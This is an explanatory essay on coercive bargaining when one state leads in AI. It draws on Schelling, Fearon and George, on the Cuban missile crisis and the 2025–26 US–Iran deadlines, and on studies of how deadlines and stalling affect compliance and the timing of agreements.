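# Deadlines, stalling and expected shifts in an AI lead during coercive bargaining

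## Coercion between nuclear powers, and what a lead in AI adds

Coercive bargaining is the use of threats to make another state do something or keep it from doing so. Much of the theory dates from the Cold War, when strategists in the United States studied what a government could achieve with nuclear weapons without firing them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed interest in the subject. A state well ahead of the others in AI might grow richer faster, break into foreign computer networks more easily and field better weapons. It might use those advantages to make demands, though no state has yet done so.

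In this section, the leader is the state ahead in AI, and the rival is the nuclear-armed state behind it. The leader demands that the rival do something, for instance halt a military AI programme or admit inspectors to its data centres. The rival can comply, stall or escalate. Stalling means putting off an answer, or complying in part, to gain time without openly refusing. Most writers on the subject cast the United States as leader and China as rival, but the theory does not depend on this.

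### Deterrence and compellence

Coercion differs from conquest because the target still has a choice. The historian Tami Davis Biddle stresses in *Coercion Theory* (2020) that a coercer needs its enemy's cooperation, however grudging, and that military officers tend to dislike this idea. A government that threatens to destroy a data centre unless the owner shuts it down is using coercion, whereas sending an air force to destroy it is what theorists call brute force.

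The economist Thomas Schelling divided coercion into deterrence and compellence, a word he coined, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). Deterrence is a threat meant to keep another state from starting something. Compellence is a threat meant to make another state do something, or stop something it is already doing. A warning from the leader to the rival not to sabotage its data centres is deterrence. The demand for inspectors is compellence, which is much harder to achieve.

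One reason is that the coercer has to move first. A state that wants to deter can prepare its threat, for example by laying a minefield, and wait for the other side to decide whether to start a clash. A state that wants to compel must start something, or commit itself irrevocably to doing so, and must be able to endure the consequences for as long as the pressure takes to work. A compellent threat also needs a time limit, because without one the target has no reason to act today. A deterrent threat can stand forever, and the state making it hopes that it will.

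Yielding to compellence is also more humiliating than yielding to deterrence, because the target has to do something that others can see and will read as submission. A state that is deterred does nothing, and it can say that it never meant to act. Schelling's example was Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese coast that Chinese Nationalist troops held with American support. Beijing never had to admit that American threats kept it away, and went on saying it would take the island in its own good time. The target of compellence must also worry about further demands. "Stop where you are" is a clear instruction, but "go back" leaves open how far, and the coercer will struggle to prove in advance that it will not ask for more. A promise that compliance will end the pressure and bring no further demands is called an assurance, and Schelling counted it as half of any threat.

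In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States went from trying to deter an action to trying to reverse it. It had warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive weapons in Cuba, and the warning failed. The Soviet Union could then leave the missiles where they were, so President Kennedy had to make the next move. He chose a naval blockade, which could not remove the missiles but put American warships in the path of Soviet freighters and left Soviet leaders to decide whether to collide with them. As Schelling observed, the blockade had some of the advantages of deterrence, since the navy could wait once it was in place. But withdrawing the missiles would still embarrass Soviet leaders, who could hardly claim that they had been about to remove them anyway.

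The political scientist Alexander Downes, whom Biddle cites, reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds about 35 percent of the time. That figure is for compellence in general, not for threats against nuclear-armed states. Nobody can estimate a comparable rate for deterrence with much confidence, because a successful deterrent threat leaves nothing to observe. Biddle argues that compellence fails because coercers misjudge what the target has at stake. In the 1960s, for example, American officials thought they were asking North Vietnam for something limited, but the North Vietnamese did not see it that way.

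### The bargaining range

Fighting costs both sides something, and most of the modern theory of war follows from that fact. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), illustrated it with two parties who must divide $100. If they agree on a split, they keep it. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. A fight is then worth $30 to each party: half of $100, less $20. Neither should accept less than $30, and neither needs to, because any split that gives both of them more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting would. If A and B are the two parties, A's share can fall anywhere between $30 and $70:

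```
0                 30                      70                100
|-----------------|=======================|-----------------|
B's best          A fights rather         B fights rather   A's best
outcome           than take less          than give more    outcome
```

The stretch marked with double lines is the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. In general terms, let the prize be worth 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be each side's cost of fighting as a fraction of the prize. Fighting is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Any division that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> is better for both sides than fighting. The range has width *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so it exists whenever fighting has any cost.

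A military advantage shifts the range but doesn't close it. Suppose A takes a lead in AI and its chance of winning rises from 50 to 70 percent, with costs unchanged. Fighting is now worth $50 to A and $10 to B, and the range runs from $50 to $90. If A holds only $40, it would do better to fight than to accept the existing division, which gives its demand for more some force. B does better to hand over $10 than to fight. The leader's advantage alone should therefore lead to a concession, not a war.

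Fearon needed three assumptions for this result. The sides can divide the prize finely, or make up the difference with money or concessions on other issues. They do not enjoy gambling. They know that there is some true chance of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. AI causes the most difficulty for these estimates. In the example, where each side's costs are $20, some split will satisfy both sides as long as their estimates of A's chances differ by no more than 40 percentage points. Planes and missiles can be counted, which limits such disagreements. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI cannot be counted in this way and that present methods of judging its capabilities are imprecise. They add that one side could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy's secret cyberattack had already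 crippled its systems.

Fearon gives only two fully rational explanations for war. The first is that governments may fail to settle because each has reason to exaggerate its strength, so neither can take the other's word. The second is the commitment problem, in which a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. This problem can arise only when bargaining lasts more than one period.

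### What a second-strike force changes

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that a state can still use to retaliate after being attacked. Submarines at sea and missile launchers on trucks are the usual examples, because an attacker cannot easily find them all. A state with such a force can still destroy its enemy's cities even after losing every battle.

In the model, the cost of war to each side now exceeds the value of almost any prize. If both costs are greater than $100, the bargaining range covers the whole line, and each side would rather give up everything in dispute than fight. The odds of winning on the battlefield are then little help in deciding where to settle. The threat to start a war also becomes hard to believe, since the threatener would lose more by carrying it out than by backing down. Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, treated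 this as the blackmailer's basic difficulty and listed the ways around it: binding oneself irrevocably, staking something one would forfeit by backing down, leaving the victim unsure what a rational actor would do, and being or seeming irrational. Costs in the model are relative to the stakes, however, so a government that expects to lose its independence or its life may find even nuclear war less disproportionate.

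Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of war. No sane government would start a nuclear war over a blockade, but it might take a step that made war somewhat more likely, through accident, panic or a local commander's decision, and then leave the other side to decide whether to let the risk grow. A crisis between nuclear powers becomes a competition in risk-taking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000 for either side, that the rival would lose 10 by conceding, and that the leader would lose 5 by dropping its demand. If each believes that the other will give way unless war comes first, the rival does better to stand firm as long as the chance of war is below 1 in 100, and the leader only while it is below 1 in 200. The rival can outlast the leader because it cares more about the outcome, and neither side's tanks or aircraft affect the calculation.

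Fearon returned to the subject thirty years after his original article, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger party can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of escalation. His main example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 percent of the population of the United States. Its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, and its government has kept building them despite American superiority in every kind of force.

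Military strength probably still matters in brinkmanship, even if the auction image suggests otherwise. The game theorist Robert Powell noted that standard accounts of brinkmanship leave out the military balance largely by assumption. In his model, a challenger can use more force only by running a higher risk of escalation, and it uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. *Threading the Needle* (2025) adds that, to succeed, the challenger needs a limited conventional operation that can achieve its aim without escalating to a level it wants to avoid.

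Statistical evidence also suggests that resolve alone does not decide nuclear crises. Matthew Kroenig, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), examined 52 pairs of opposing states in nuclear crises and found that the side with nuclear superiority was more likely to win, even after allowing for conventional strength. He also found some evidence that the stakes matter. Fifty-two pairs is a small sample for such a claim. Because Kroenig measured nuclear advantage, his result applies to an AI leader only if its lead also shifts the nuclear balance.

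### What a lead in AI could give the leader

Economic weight is the most ordinary possibility. A richer state can cut others off from its markets, pay them for concessions and outspend them on arms. Biddle recalls that in 1956 President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel halt their attack on Egypt. Britain already had nuclear weapons, and they did not help it. But Britain was an ally of the United States, and Suez was not a matter of national survival, so the case is weak evidence of how a hostile government would respond to a demand to give up technology it expects to depend on.

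Cyber capability and better conventional forces come closer to military compulsion. In his 2025 chapter, Fearon says the most likely gains are faster, more accurate targeting and deeper penetration of an enemy's networks. He cites Azerbaijan's early use of drones in conquering Nagorno-Karabakh as an example of the advantage a first user can have. If one side could disable the other's command systems while protecting its own, its conventional attacks would become much more effective, at least for a time. Against a nuclear power, he expects such advantages to matter for marginal territory but not for vital interests. Turning new ideas into usable forces also takes manufacturing, training and exercises, which gives the other side time to respond.

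Researchers disagree about how much coercive power this provides, because they disagree about whether AI could undermine a rival's second-strike force. Fearon thinks AI will not undo nuclear deterrence. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large lead could, by making defence cheap. If an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. If AI design work cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the attacker spends ten times as much. The same savings would pay for satellites to track submarines and mobile launchers. A leader that reached this point could credibly threaten to win almost any war, which would give it enormous leverage without firing anything. Pimpale expects that AI could cut military costs tenfold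 by the mid-2030s, but the forecast is rough because his evidence for the size of the savings comes largely from the accounts of two space-launch companies.

Some writers go further and suggest that the first state to build AI that outperforms people at most mental work would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines this as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Expert opinion offers little help in choosing among these views. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior figures in American national security for *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, and none was confident of predicting how AI would affect relations between states.

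The rival still has to answer the demand, based on what it believes. The odds in the one-shot model stay fixed, but the rival has to judge both today's odds and next year's. The expected shift is the change in relative power that the rival expects if nothing interrupts the trend. A rival that expects to catch up has reason to stall, because its position improves each month. One that expects to fall further behind has less to gain from waiting, and may fear that conceding now will make the next demand harder to refuse. Pruet and colleagues argue that the state behind has little reason to attack if AI brings its benefits gradually, but is more tempted to if the benefits arrive abruptly and settle the contest. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises the possibility that a government facing the loss of its sovereignty would accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. Whether the rival complies, stalls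 or escalates therefore depends on the size of the lead when the demand arrives and on how the rival expects the lead to change.

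## Why a demand for action needs a deadline, and how targets stall

A rival wants time if it expects its position to improve, or even if it only hopes the leader will lose interest. How much time it gets depends largely on whether the leader has set a deadline to comply and what happens when that deadline arrives.

### How long the limit should be

Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* gives the standard argument for setting a deadline. Suppose the leader tells the rival to shut down three data centres that train military AI systems, and threatens to cut off its foreign trade if it does not, but sets no date. If the rival waits a day, it keeps the data centres running and brings the penalty no closer. The same is true every day after that, so "tomorrow never comes", in Schelling's words, and the rival never has to refuse.

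A deadline sets the day on which the rival will be penalized if it has not complied. Let *m* be the shortest time in which the rival could comply and *T* the time the leader allows. If *m* is 10 days and *T* is 30, the rival can do nothing for 20 days and still comply in time. Meanwhile, the leader may lose an election or its allies, or the rival's own AI may improve. A much longer deadline removes most of the pressure. But if *T* is shorter than *m*, the rival will suffer the penalty whatever it does, so it has no reason to begin complying.

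The leader can also keep up the threat only for a limited time *H*. Troops cannot stay on alert forever, and sanctions hurt the leader's exporters too. A workable deadline *T* has to satisfy *m* ≤ *T* ≤ *H*. Schelling's example of a threat that makes no sense is one to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians are out by next month. The punishment would come before anyone could tell whether the Russians had complied.

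When *m* is greater than *H*, no date will work for the demand as it stands, and the coercer has to ask for something quicker. Schelling suggested pledges or hostages that the coercer can use to enforce the rest of the demand after the crisis has passed. When the British air force bombed the villages of Arab tribes that had been raiding, its terms included hostages and a fine. A government can cut the power to an AI data centre in hours, but it would probably need months to agree on an inspection system and let the inspectors in. A leader in a hurry would have to demand the shutdown first and negotiate the inspections afterwards. It would also have to guess at *m*, which the rival knows better and has reason to exaggerate.

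In *Western Use of Coercive Diplomacy after the Cold War* (1998), the Danish political scientist Peter Viggo Jakobsen listed a specific deadline as one of four requirements of an ideal policy. The others were a threat to defeat the target quickly and at little cost, an inducement to comply, and an assurance against further demands. He was concerned that a target given no date would infer that the coercer was unwilling to act, and so be encouraged to stall.

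### Four ways to press a demand

Not everyone thinks a stated deadline is essential. The political scientist Alexander George distinguished four forms of coercive pressure, which differ mainly in how much freedom they leave the target. *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, by George and Simons, applies them to seven American cases.

An ultimatum consists of a specific demand, a time limit and a threat of punishment. The target can comply, refuse, attack first or give an answer that is neither yes nor no, but it cannot easily pretend to have plenty of time.

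In a tacit ultimatum, the coercer leaves the date or the penalty unstated and conveys urgency by other means, such as putting forces on alert. The target has to guess how long it has. It can claim to have misunderstood, but it can also give way without publicly bowing to a deadline. George and Simons count the American oil embargo against Japan in 1941 as a tacit ultimatum, because Japan's shrinking fuel supply set the time limit. Japan's leaders chose to start a war that December.

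A coercer can also announce that it will raise the pressure step by step, which George called the gradual turning of the screw. The target can endure each step, find out how much it hurts, and put off its decision until the next step looks unbearable.

The mildest form is try-and-see, in which the coercer makes a demand, takes one limited step and waits for a reaction before deciding on another, so the target can wait too. American air attacks on North Vietnam in early 1965 took this form, and Hanoi's leaders apparently read them as an attempt to improve Washington's position for negotiations. President Johnson may have avoided an ultimatum because he feared that carrying it out would lead China and the Soviet Union to intervene.

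Governments often move from one form to another. George and Hall, in the first edition of the same book, describe how the Kennedy administration went from try-and-see to a tacit ultimatum in Laos. Of the seven cases in the later edition, four involved an ultimatum or tacit ultimatum. Two of those succeeded (Laos and Cuba) and two failed (Japan in 1941 and Iraq in 1990–91). In the other three, coercion failed in Vietnam and had ambiguous results in Libya and Nicaragua. George and Simons doubted that success requires an ultimatum, but admitted that their cases could not settle the matter. The United States also made substantial concessions in both successes, so it is hard to say how much the time pressure contributed.

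Unlike an AI leader's demand, George's cases were efforts to stop or reverse something the target had done. He reserved the term "coercive diplomacy" for such efforts and called threats to extract something new blackmail. A rival told to give up its own AI programme would probably see the demand as blackmail, and other governments might agree. The leader could then count on less international support than the United States had over Cuba or Kuwait.

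Slow pressure sometimes works without a deadline because each day of delay hurts the target. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans. President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left, and the army withdrew. Schelling pointed out that with such pressure there is no single moment at which the coercer might back down. But the French depended completely on those supplies. For export controls to work this way, an AI leader's rival would have to lose more from each month of controls than it gained from another month of development.

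### Six ways to stall

Now suppose the leader gives the rival thirty days to shut down the three data centres and admit inspectors. The rival wants to avoid both obeying and being penalised, so it can look for responses that are each too minor to justify the threatened penalty. Schelling discussed a similar method, known as salami tactics, in which a state encroaches on another's commitments in steps too small to provoke a reaction. A stalling target withholds compliance a little at a time in much the same way.

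**Asking for clarification.** A rival can stall by asking what a demand covers, such as whether "military AI" includes a weather model that the navy uses. Demands to change something usually leave such questions open, so the rival can ask them in apparent good faith. A leader that imposed its penalty while the rival was waiting for a reply would look as though it had never wanted compliance. After President Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader in March 2025, Iran's foreign ministry said it was still studying the letter and drafting a response, as Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported. The leader's best answer is to name the sites and define the activities beforehand, and to say that questions will not extend the deadline. Precision seems to help in any case. The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy*, which examined more than 100 American actions between 1991 and 2018, found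 that non-specific demands made success less likely. However, a precise list also shows the rival what the leader has left out.

A rival can stall by accepting the demand in principle and saying it will work out the details later. If the leader then imposes sanctions, it is punishing a government that has just agreed, and its own allies will ask why it cannot wait. The leader can instead ask for one visible act within days, such as cutting the power to one data centre. A sincere rival would lose little by doing this. If the rival does not do it, the delay has been only a few days, and the leader can more easily explain what it does next.

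Partial compliance may be the hardest stalling tactic to answer, because it changes the leader's calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full compliance is worth 10 to the leader and enforcing the demand costs it 6. If the rival refuses outright, enforcement is worthwhile. Once the rival has delivered a little more than 40 percent of the demand, the remainder is worth less than 6, and enforcement is no longer worthwhile. In general, if the demand is worth *v* and enforcement costs *k*, the rival can stop after delivering a fraction just above 1 − *k*/*v*. Enforcement costs more against a nuclear-armed rival. If the cost rises to 9, the rival has to deliver only a little over 10 percent.

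Before the Gulf War, American officials worried that Saddam Hussein would announce a partial or conditional withdrawal from Kuwait and keep some of his gains. According to George and Simons, informed journalists called this the administration's "nightmare scenario". The calculation assumes that the coercer has only one large penalty. If it also has smaller penalties, it can match them to the demands still unmet and ask for the most valuable item first.

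A rival can stall by opening talks. The leader said it wanted talks, so attacking during them looks like bad faith. It also does lasting damage to trust. In April 2026, an Iranian diplomat told the Associated Press that his government no longer trusted the Trump administration because the United States had bombed Iran twice during earlier rounds of talks (Bedayn, 2026, *Trump has delayed several deadlines for Iran*). The leader can say at the start that negotiations will not extend the deadline. Better still, it can require the rival to suspend the disputed activity during the talks, because a rival that has stopped training new models has much less to gain from prolonging them.

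A target can stall by bringing in a mediator. The mediator has its own timetable and has prestige at stake, and the leader will offend it by acting while it is still at work. Mediators also tend to want more time. When a 60-day limit on American-Iranian negotiations was about to run out in August 2026, Pakistan, which had helped broker the arrangement, said it hoped for an extension. The leader can accept a mediator on condition that its mission ends by the original date. The leader can also use third parties to add pressure, as the Kennedy administration did during the Laos crisis when it used meetings with Indian, British and Soviet leaders to convey that time was short.

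A rival can stall by disputing how its compliance is verified. It says it has shut everything down but objects to the inspectors' nationality, the rooms they want to enter, or the copying of its files. Some of these objections would be reasonable, since an inspector in a data centre could learn a great deal unrelated to the demand. If the leader then punishes the rival, it has to persuade others that the rival has not complied, possibly by revealing secret intelligence. The leader does better to choose a test it can carry out from outside. For example, a satellite can show whether a data centre is still giving off heat, although not what the computers are doing or whether the work has moved elsewhere.

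Schelling also noted that a reputation for sometimes reacting unreasonably makes loopholes less tempting, because the target cannot tell which small evasion will bring the full penalty. Such a reputation might discourage several of these tactics at once, but it is dangerous to cultivate against a nuclear-armed state and would make the leader's promises of restraint harder to believe.

### When the limit expires

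If the rival is still stalling on the last day, the leader can carry out its threat or grant more time. It can also let the date pass and say nothing, which amounts to an extension without conditions.

Carrying out the threat hurts the leader too and does not itself produce compliance. The leader made the threat hoping not to have to act on it. Schelling worried that the Soviet Union would expect the United States to think again and find a way to grant what his children called "one more chance".

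An extension does the leader no immediate harm, but it gives the rival evidence that the leader is bluffing. Suppose the rival initially thinks the leader is equally likely to be bluffing or serious. A bluffer will always extend the deadline, while a serious leader will do so 30 percent of the time, perhaps because its forces are not ready. The rival should then put the chance that the leader is serious at 23 percent after one extension and 8 percent after a second. These figures are invented, but any extension that a bluffer would be more likely to grant should lower the rival's estimate.

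An extension does less damage to the leader's credibility when even a determined leader would have granted it. If the rival has just shut down one of the three data centres, a leader that means its threat might extend 90 percent of the time, and after two such extensions the rival would still see a 45 percent chance that the leader means it. A leader should therefore extend the deadline only in return for something the rival would not give up just to gain a few weeks, and it should say what it got.

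Fixing a date also restricts the leader, whose forces have to be ready on that day even if another crisis has broken out. The rival knows when to expect action and can use the time before then to move equipment or copy its AI models to other sites. It may also attack before the date. George and Simons list such an attack among four risks of ultimatums. The others are that the target refuses because it thinks the threat is a bluff, that it refuses because it finds acceptance too humiliating, and that it gives an equivocal reply. If the target refuses, the coercer has to decide whether to act.

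The side making a demand can keep some freedom over timing by making the date the start of a period in which it might act. The United Nations gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait. As George and Simons describe it, the date originally marked the point after which war might begin, without specifying when it would. It became an ordinary deadline as it approached and the Bush administration began to fear a partial withdrawal. The air campaign started within two days of the date.

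A nuclear-armed rival has little reason to believe a threat of all-out war, so the choice of penalty matters even more than the choice of deadline. A threat to begin a blockade, a cyber sabotage campaign or a ban on chip exports is easier to believe, because the leader might prefer carrying it out to doing nothing.

### Cuba, October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case in which a short deadline preceded a nuclear power's retreat. When President Kennedy first demanded the removal of the missiles, on 22 October, he set no deadline. But by Schelling's account, the naval quarantine he announced that day gave the Soviet government about 48 hours to tell its ships whether to seek a collision.

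On 25 October 1962, in the UN Security Council, the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson asked his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, whether the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba. He said he was prepared to wait for the answer until hell froze over. Stevenson could wait because he was only asking for an admission, and he had aerial photographs to show if Zorin kept silent. A demand to remove the missiles could not be left open in this way. Soviet crews were still getting them ready to fire, and the quarantine could not stop work on the island, so an attack on the launch sites became more dangerous each day Washington waited.

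Two days later a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. That evening the president's brother Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kennedy said the United States needed a commitment by the next day that the missiles would go, and that it would otherwise remove them itself. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, Kennedy asked for a clear answer and warned against a drawn-out discussion. In his record of the meeting, Kennedy wrote that he had called this a statement of fact and not an ultimatum. He confirmed that the United States would pledge not to invade Cuba, and said privately that American missiles in Turkey would be gone within months. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal the following morning.

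Khrushchev could meet the demand in the time allowed because he only had to promise to dismantle the missiles, though removing them took weeks. Fidel Castro refused to let inspectors into Cuba to verify the removal, so the American and Soviet governments arranged for Soviet ships to uncover the missiles at sea, where American crews could count them.

It is uncertain how much the time limit itself contributed. George and Simons warn against treating the ultimatum as the only or main cause, because Kennedy combined it with persuasion and large concessions, and he asked only for the missiles' removal and left Castro in power. Khrushchev also seems to have been leaning towards withdrawal before Dobrynin's report reached him. The private channel probably made it easier for him to give way, because with a public deadline he would have had to yield in front of his allies, on a date his opponent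 had chosen.

### The deadlines set for Iran

The United States has set Iran a series of deadlines since 2025. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but the record of these deadlines is recent and detailed.

| Limit set | Time allowed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Two months to reach a nuclear agreement | Talks began on 12 April; Israel attacked on 13 June |
| 21 March 2026 | 48 hours to open the Strait of Hormuz | Trump postponed strikes for five days |
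| 23 March 2026 | Five days | Trump added ten days before it ran out |
| 26 March 2026 | Until 6 April | Trump moved the limit to 7 April |
| 5 April 2026 | Until 8 p.m. on 7 April | Ceasefire on 7 April |
| June 2026 | 60 days to reach a final settlement | Expired on 17 August without a settlement |

Trump said in his letter of March 2025 that he did not want open-ended negotiations. He had reason to hurry, since Iran, according to Axios, already had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for six bombs if it enriched the material further. But it was unclear whether the two-month limit ran from the letter's delivery or from the start of talks. *Trump Sends Iran Letter Amid Military Threats* (Davenport, 2025) reports that an Emirati official delivered the letter on 12 March, so the limit expired in mid-May if it ran from delivery.

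Iran's supreme leader called the offer a deception, and hours later Iran's mission to the UN said some negotiations were possible. The formal reply, sent through Oman, rejected direct talks under military threats but left room for indirect ones (Brovko, *Iran responds to Trumpʼs letter with proposal to start new nuclear talks*). Talks opened on 12 April, which Dhingra (2025), citing CNN, gives as the start of the 60-day count. Starting the count with the talks gave Iran an extra month.

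Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, just after the deadline passed and with another round of talks planned. Trump told CNN that he had given Iran a 60-day warning and that this was day 61. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites nine days after Israel's attack. This sequence doesn't establish whether the expired deadline caused the attack or merely helped to justify it, especially since Israel struck first, not the United States. But it suggests that ongoing negotiations will not always protect a target once a deadline has passed.

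Trump set the deadlines of March and April 2026 during a war that the United States and Israel had begun on 28 February. Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas. Bedayn recounts that Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power plants unless it reopened the strait within 48 hours, then extended the deadline three times, from two days to seventeen in total. His threats grew as the deadline moved, and by the end he was threatening every bridge in the country and warning that "a whole civilization will die tonight". A coercer whose earlier deadlines have lost credibility might well escalate in this way, though Trump had often combined extreme threats with optimism about talks.

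A ceasefire came on the day of the last deadline, which is some evidence that repeated extensions don't make a deadline worthless. But the ceasefire did not mean that Iran had complied. In late May the two sides were still discussing how to formalise it and reopen the strait, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*.

In June, the United States and Iran agreed to end the war and settle the nuclear dispute within 60 days. The agreement collapsed within weeks, after Iran fired on ships using a route outside its control and the United States responded with air strikes. The Associated Press reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026) that the two sides were further apart when the deadline expired than at the start. The report describes the American government as having no good options. Renewed escalation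 would use up scarce missile interceptors and raise fuel prices before the congressional elections, while accepting Iran's terms would amount to admitting defeat. Trump refused to extend the deadline, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump rules out more time for Iran deal talks* (2026), and kept up a naval blockade, a return to slow pressure that needs no deadline.

By early November there was still no deal. Hafezi and Choukeir's *Iran, US still far apart on deal* (2026) reported that Qatar had stepped up its mediation and that Trump would not rule out new strikes. Days later he called renewed attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). By then Iran had offered to reopen the strait within two days and warned of military retaliation if Washington did not accept its terms, according to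 Hindustan Times' *Iran's FM Abbas Araghchi gives ultimatum to US on ending war* (2026).

These events show how a vague starting date helps a target, how easily a coercer grants one extension after another, and how unattractive action can look when the deadline expires, even against a much weaker target. They provide little evidence about whether a leader would carry out its threat against a nuclear power, because the United States could bomb Iran without risking the destruction of American cities. A nuclear-armed rival could reasonably expect more patience and would have more reason to test it.

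### What the datasets record

Larger collections of cases give a rough success rate but do not isolate the effect of a deadline. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 episodes in which one state demanded a material change from another and threatened force. Targets complied in full in 41.4 percent of them, somewhat more than the 35 percent that Downes drew from five studies, although definitions of success vary. Sechser left out threats between states already at war, so the Hormuz deadlines of 2026 would not have been included.

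Sechser did not require a deadline, and he notes that explicit ones are rare because leaders like to keep their options open. Schelling's claim that compellence must have a time limit is therefore doubtful as a description of what governments do, even if his reasoning about incentives is right. Sechser thinks researchers should test whether deadlines improve the odds of success.

The nearest thing to a test is a collection of 87 ultimatums from 1920 to 2020 by Tim Sweijs of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), each combining a demand, a deadline and a threat of violence. HCSS's *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy* reports that targets complied with almost half. That is a little higher than Sechser's figure, but the two collections use different definitions and periods. Governments may also issue ultimatums mostly when they expect them to work, or when they want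 a pretext for war. The average is hard to interpret because Sweijs's categories include both bluffs and conditional declarations of war.

In Sechser's data, a show of force makes a larger difference than a deadline. Threats with a show of force succeeded 50 percent of the time, against 12.5 percent for those without one. A leader that sets a date but moves no forces may be neglecting the more important part of its threat. These are simple comparisons, however, and governments may mobilise mainly when they care most about winning, which could explain some of the gap.

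Stronger challengers were not more successful. Challengers that outspent their targets on arms got full compliance in 36 percent of episodes, compared with 60 percent for those that did not. Nuclear states threatening non-nuclear ones succeeded in 6 of 33 cases. Strong states may ask for more, or their targets may fear that giving in will bring further demands. In either case, a large advantage and a firm deadline might not be enough for an AI leader to get compliance. However, few cases in the data resemble an AI leader's position. Only 20 of the 242 challenger-target pairs were between major powers, and several of those predate nuclear weapons.

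## What bargainers do as a deadline nears

Historical datasets are a poor guide to how bargainers behave as time runs out, because they mainly record how each threat ended. Experiments and court cases are more useful, although the people in them are usually arguing over money.

### Late agreements and failures

In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker had pairs of people divide lottery tickets for cash prizes. The players were strangers who bargained through computers, and pairs that didn't agree before time ran out got nothing. Agreements clustered in the final seconds. Changing the experimental conditions affected the terms of the agreements much more than their timing.

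Litigants behave in a similar way. In a sample of court cases that Williams examined in 1983, 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13 percent on the day of the trial.

If bargainers lose nothing by waiting, each has a reason to hold out for the chance to make the last offer before the deadline, because whoever makes it can tell the other side to take it or get nothing.

*Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* reports an experiment that varied the time pressure on pairs of bargainers. First proposals, concessions and settlements were much the same whatever the pressure, but more pairs failed to agree when time was short, especially if their first proposals had been far apart. Hurried pairs were also less likely to settle on an equal split, although that might seem the obvious way to finish quickly. Among pairs that agreed, last-moment agreements were more common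 under time pressure, but this difference disappeared when the analysis included pairs that failed to agree. Some of the apparent rush to agree may therefore result from leaving those pairs out.

An AI leader and its rival would probably start far apart, so the higher failure rate is the more worrying result for them.

### Why private information delays agreement

*Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information* (William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz, 2013) explains both why bargainers agree late and why talks break down. In its model, a seller makes a series of offers to a buyer who alone knows what the goods are worth to him. The seller cannot commit to holding the price, so the buyer expects it to fall. Buyers who value the goods highly accept early, and the others wait for a lower price. At the deadline the seller has no time to cut the price again, and many of the buyers who waited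 therefore accept the last offer. The rest refuse, and their deals fail.

A simplified version with only the last offer shows why that offer can fail even when a deal would benefit both sides. Suppose the goods are worth nothing to the seller and anything from $0 to $100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. At $50, half of buyers would accept, so the seller would earn $25 on average, more than at any other price. At $20, 80 percent would accept, but the seller would average only $16. The seller therefore asks for $50, even though there is a 50 percent chance of no sale.

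If failing to agree also costs the buyer $20, he will pay up to $20 more than the goods are worth to him, and the seller's best price rises to $60. Buyers who value the goods at $40 or more accept, so the chance of a deal rises from 50 to 60 percent. Fuchs and Skrzypacz also find in their full model that when disagreement is worse for the parties, they agree more often, and a larger proportion of the agreements come right at the deadline.

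In a coercive crisis, the rival is like the buyer, because it knows better than the leader how much it would lose by giving up its AI programme. If it expects the leader to soften the demand, it should wait, even if it finds the present terms acceptable. A leader that can extend its deadline is in a weaker position than the seller, because it may make another offer after the one it calls final.

Game theorists have also studied bargaining in which each side has a deadline that the other cannot see. In theory, both sides should wait until the earlier deadline, when the side facing it concedes everything. They wait because making a reasonable offer sooner would reveal that they were short of time. An AI leader's announced deadline may matter less than how long it can actually keep up its threat, and it has good reason to hide that limit.

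In all of these cases, a bargainer who dislikes the final offer can only refuse it. A nuclear-armed rival can also escalate.

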